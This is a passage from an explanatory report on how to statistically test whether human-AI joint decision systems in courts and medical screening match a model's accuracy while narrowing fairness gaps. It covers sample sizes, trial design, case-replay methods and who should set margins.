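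The correction is not needed here, because a fairness gain without a loss of accuracy requires success on every test. It is needed when success on any one test would be enough. If the claim is false, at least one of its conditions does not hold, and the test of that condition has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that every test passes can be no higher, so the chance of accepting a false claim is also at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Auerbach and colleagues use it when they keep the largest of three p-values.

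The correction is needed again if researchers try several fairness measures and announce success on whichever one improved.

Requiring every test to pass makes real improvements harder to detect. If two independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that both do is 64%. The FDA suggests giving each test a 90% chance, which makes the joint chance at least 80%, because the two 10% chances of missing the effect add up to at most 20%. The FDA does not let researchers recover the lost power by raising each test's significance level from 5% to 6% or 7%.

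### How many cases

In September 2026, Khosravi and Huo gave a formula for a number of cases that is large enough to pass two tests together:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ²/d²

For 5% one-sided tests, z₁ is 1.645. An 80% chance of passing both tests requires a 90% chance of passing each, so z₂ is 1.282. The square of their sum is about 8.57. σ² is the variance of the difference on a single case, and *d* is the distance between the true difference and the value that the test has to rule out. Khosravi and Huo wrote the formula for showing that a joint system beats its baselines, but it also works for a non-inferiority margin if you treat a 2-point margin as a required improvement of −2 points.

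For the accuracy test, score a case 1 if only the joint system is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two differ in correctness on 15% of cases and are equally accurate. Then 7.5% of cases score 1 and 7.5% score −1, so the average is 0 and the variance is 0.15. The test has to rule out a loss of 0.02:

n = 8.57 × 0.15/0.02² ≈ 3,200 cases

The answer changes a lot if the two are not equally accurate:

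| Joint system's true accuracy | Cases needed with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| 1 point above the model's | 1,400 |
| Same as the model's | 3,200 |
| 1 point below the model's | 12,800 |

For the gap test, take the false-positive gap. Only true negatives count, here meaning everyone who does not have the disease or would not reoffend, whether or not the system flags them. Suppose the joint system and the model again differ in correctness on 15% of them in each group. The change in the gap is the change in one group's false positive rate minus the change in the other's, so the two variances add up to 0.30. To detect a fall of 3 points:

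n = 8.57 × 0.30/0.03² ≈ 2,900 true negatives per group

The gap test needs about 8,200 cases in total if 70% of people are true negatives and the groups are the same size. If one group makes up only a fifth of the cases, it needs nearly 13,000. Both totals are far larger than the accuracy test requires.

These figures assume that cases are independent, every outcome is known, the gap keeps the same direction, and researchers know what both the model and the joint system decided in each case. If the model and the joint system instead decided separate sets of cases and were each 80% accurate, the accuracy test would need about 13,700 cases rather than 3,200.

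The better-model test can require far more data. With three tests, each needs a 93.3% chance of passing, which raises the multiplier in the sample-size calculation from 8.57 to 9.90. If the joint system's gap is only one percentage point smaller than the constrained model's, with the same 15% disagreement, the test needs about 29,700 true negatives per group. A single court could hardly collect that many, so this test is realistic only where people improve substantially on the best available model.

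### Designing the trial

The trial needs real judges, doctors or caseworkers making real decisions. Researchers should assign cases at random to people working alone, people working with the model and, where the law allows, the model alone. In every arm, they should record the model's decision before anyone acts. Ben-Michael and colleagues had a recommendation for every case in Dane County, including those where the judge did not see it.

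Outcomes should be known for every case, whatever the decision was. A screening trial can come close by following every woman for several years, whether or not a doctor recalled her. A bail trial without a model-alone arm gives only a range for the difference between the joint system and the model. It should pass only if the worst end of that range is within the margin. In the earlier bail example, the judge's advantage over the formula was between −2.5 and 16.3 points, which would narrowly fail with a 2-point margin, even before allowing for chance.

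The people being judged should not know whether the decision-maker saw the model's advice, because that knowledge could change how they behave.

The trial also needs enough decision-makers. The accuracy test above works only if the standard error is below about 0.68 points. If the amount that judges add to the model varies between them with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, a trial with 20 judges has a standard error of at least 5.5/√20, or 1.2 points, no matter how many cases they decide. With 100 judges, about 90 cases each would be enough. Dane County's trial mostly tested one person, so it could not have met this threshold for judges in general, however long it ran.

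A poorly run study can make a bad system look acceptable. A draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that flaws in a trial tend to make two treatments look more alike, which helps a treatment pass a non-inferiority test. Recording errors have the same effect here. If clerks record 10% of outcomes wrongly at random, every measured difference in accuracy shrinks by a fifth, so a true loss of 2.4 points looks like 1.9 and seems to fall within a 2-point margin.

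Finally, the result may not last. Staff may come to trust the model too much or lose practice at judging cases without it, and a software update can turn helpful overrides into harmful ones. An agency should repeat the tests on a schedule and after every major update.

### Choosing which baseline to measure

An agency that already uses a joint system may not know what the model or its staff would have decided alone. It can find out by replaying cases, either running the model by itself or asking someone to judge the case without it. Replays cost money, especially those that need a person. Khosravi and Huo's method, TEAM-DESIGN, selects which cases to replay, and how, when the aim is to show that the joint system outperforms both the model alone and staff alone.

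It starts with a pilot in which the human alone, the model alone and the joint system all handle every case. After that, each new case has one probability of a human-only replay and another of a model-only replay. Each probability is

q = √(λs/(ηd²c))

*s* is how hard the missing result is to predict, *d* is the joint system's estimated lead over that baseline, minus any required improvement, and *c* is the cost of the replay. The weight λ moves money towards whichever comparison needs more evidence, and η keeps spending within the budget. Other things being equal, a replay that costs four times as much happens half as often. The method also keeps every probability between a small minimum and 1.

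Replaying a random sample of cases corrects the pilot's predictions for the rest, so a bad pilot wastes money but does not bias the result. Suppose evaluators predict from the pilot that the model alone would be right in 70% of 1,000 similar cases, and then replay a random 200 of them. If the model is right in 130 of the 200, the estimate for all 1,000 falls to 65%.

Khosravi and Huo ran simulations in which the joint system was better than both baselines. They compared TEAM-DESIGN with Neyman allocation, an older method that accounts for difficulty and cost but not the size of each lead, and with equal probabilities for every replay. The table gives the share of runs in which each method showed that the joint system beat both baselines.

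| | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both comparisons similarly hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| One much harder, only 1,000 cases instead of 3,000 | 30.3% | 30.6% | 33.1% |

TEAM-DESIGN helps when the joint system's lead over one baseline is much narrower than its lead over the other and there are enough cases to measure the narrower lead. When both comparisons are similarly hard, a noisy pilot can skew it too heavily toward one of them, and even equal probabilities do better. When the joint system tied with one baseline, TEAM-DESIGN wrongly indicated success in fewer than 4% of runs, even with a deliberately misleading pilot.

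TEAM-DESIGN was also tested on real chest X-ray readings, with the average scores shifted to create a narrow lead of 0.010 over the model. With a fifth of the budget for replaying everything, its typical error in estimating that lead was 0.0104. This was well below the 0.0157 for Neyman allocation, but still about as large as the lead.

Many agencies can avoid part of the problem by saving the model's output from the start, so they only have to replay the human baseline. TEAM-DESIGN measures average performance, so an agency interested in fairness would also have to replay enough cases from each group.

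### What weaker evidence can support

Few agencies will run the full trial soon, but other kinds of evidence can support narrower claims. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trial that randomises advice, with no model-alone arm | Whether advice changes real decision-makers' errors and gaps | How the joint system compares with the model, except as a range |
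| Professionals judging past cases with known outcomes | Whether they beat the model on accuracy and gaps | Whether they would decide the same way with real people affected |
| Court or agency records from before and after a change | Whether a gap in decisions grew or shrank | Accuracy, and whether something else caused the change |
| Experiments with laypeople | Whether a kind of advice can produce uneven responses | How professionals would respond |
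| Simulated experts | Whether a method works under stated assumptions | Whether people fit the assumptions |
| Opinions of the people using the system | Whether they find it useful | Whether it reduces errors or gaps |

The ranking of evidence depends partly on the question. Studies in which professionals judge past cases rank above official records because researchers can compare the professionals' decisions with the model's on both accuracy and fairness. If the only question is whether a new policy widened the racial gap in bail, official records are better, as in the Kentucky study.

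A hospital could also combine a study of past cases with a randomised trial. If its doctors passed all three tests on the past cases, and the trial then showed that advice affected their live decisions in much the same way, the case for the joint system would be fairly strong, even if the trial had no arm in which the model decided alone.

### Who should set the margin and the fairness measure

A company selling a joint system benefits from a wide margin. The European Medicines Agency says in its draft guideline that researchers should base the margin on how large a loss would matter to patients, and it recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. If no trial of a feasible size could rule out a loss that matters, the agency wants researchers to say so rather than pick a margin they can achieve.

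It also rejects the argument that the margin can be wider because a treatment will probably have other advantages. For a joint system, this would mean that a court could not allow a 5-point loss of accuracy just because it expected fairness to improve. The court would have to demonstrate the gain and measure the loss, then decide openly whether the trade was worth making.

Even a 2-point margin for lost accuracy can be far too generous. If 6 in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, a system that missed every cancer would lose at most 0.6 points of accuracy. Screening programmes need a separate margin for missed cancers, and courts may want one for violent crimes by people they release.

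The choice of fairness measure also affects people differently. False positives are the main risk to defendants who would not reoffend, and false negatives are the main risk to future victims. The gap between groups in one error rate can shrink while the gap in the other grows, so if both matter, the agency should test both, even though this requires a larger sample.

Researchers also have to decide how large a reduction in the gap is worth having, since a big enough study can detect a trivial one. US federal appeals courts disagree about whether to consider a disparity's practical importance. Auerbach and colleagues, in a January 2025 revision of their paper, cite a review of employment cases in which six of these courts favoured considering it and three opposed it.

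Choosing the accuracy margin and the fairness measure means deciding who should bear the harm from mistakes, so a legislature or public regulator should make these choices for courts and welfare agencies, after hearing from the people affected by each kind of error. Developers can help by showing which combinations of accuracy and fairness a model alone can reach. The margin and measure should be made public before the trial starts, because once the results are known, it is easy to choose a pair that the system passes.
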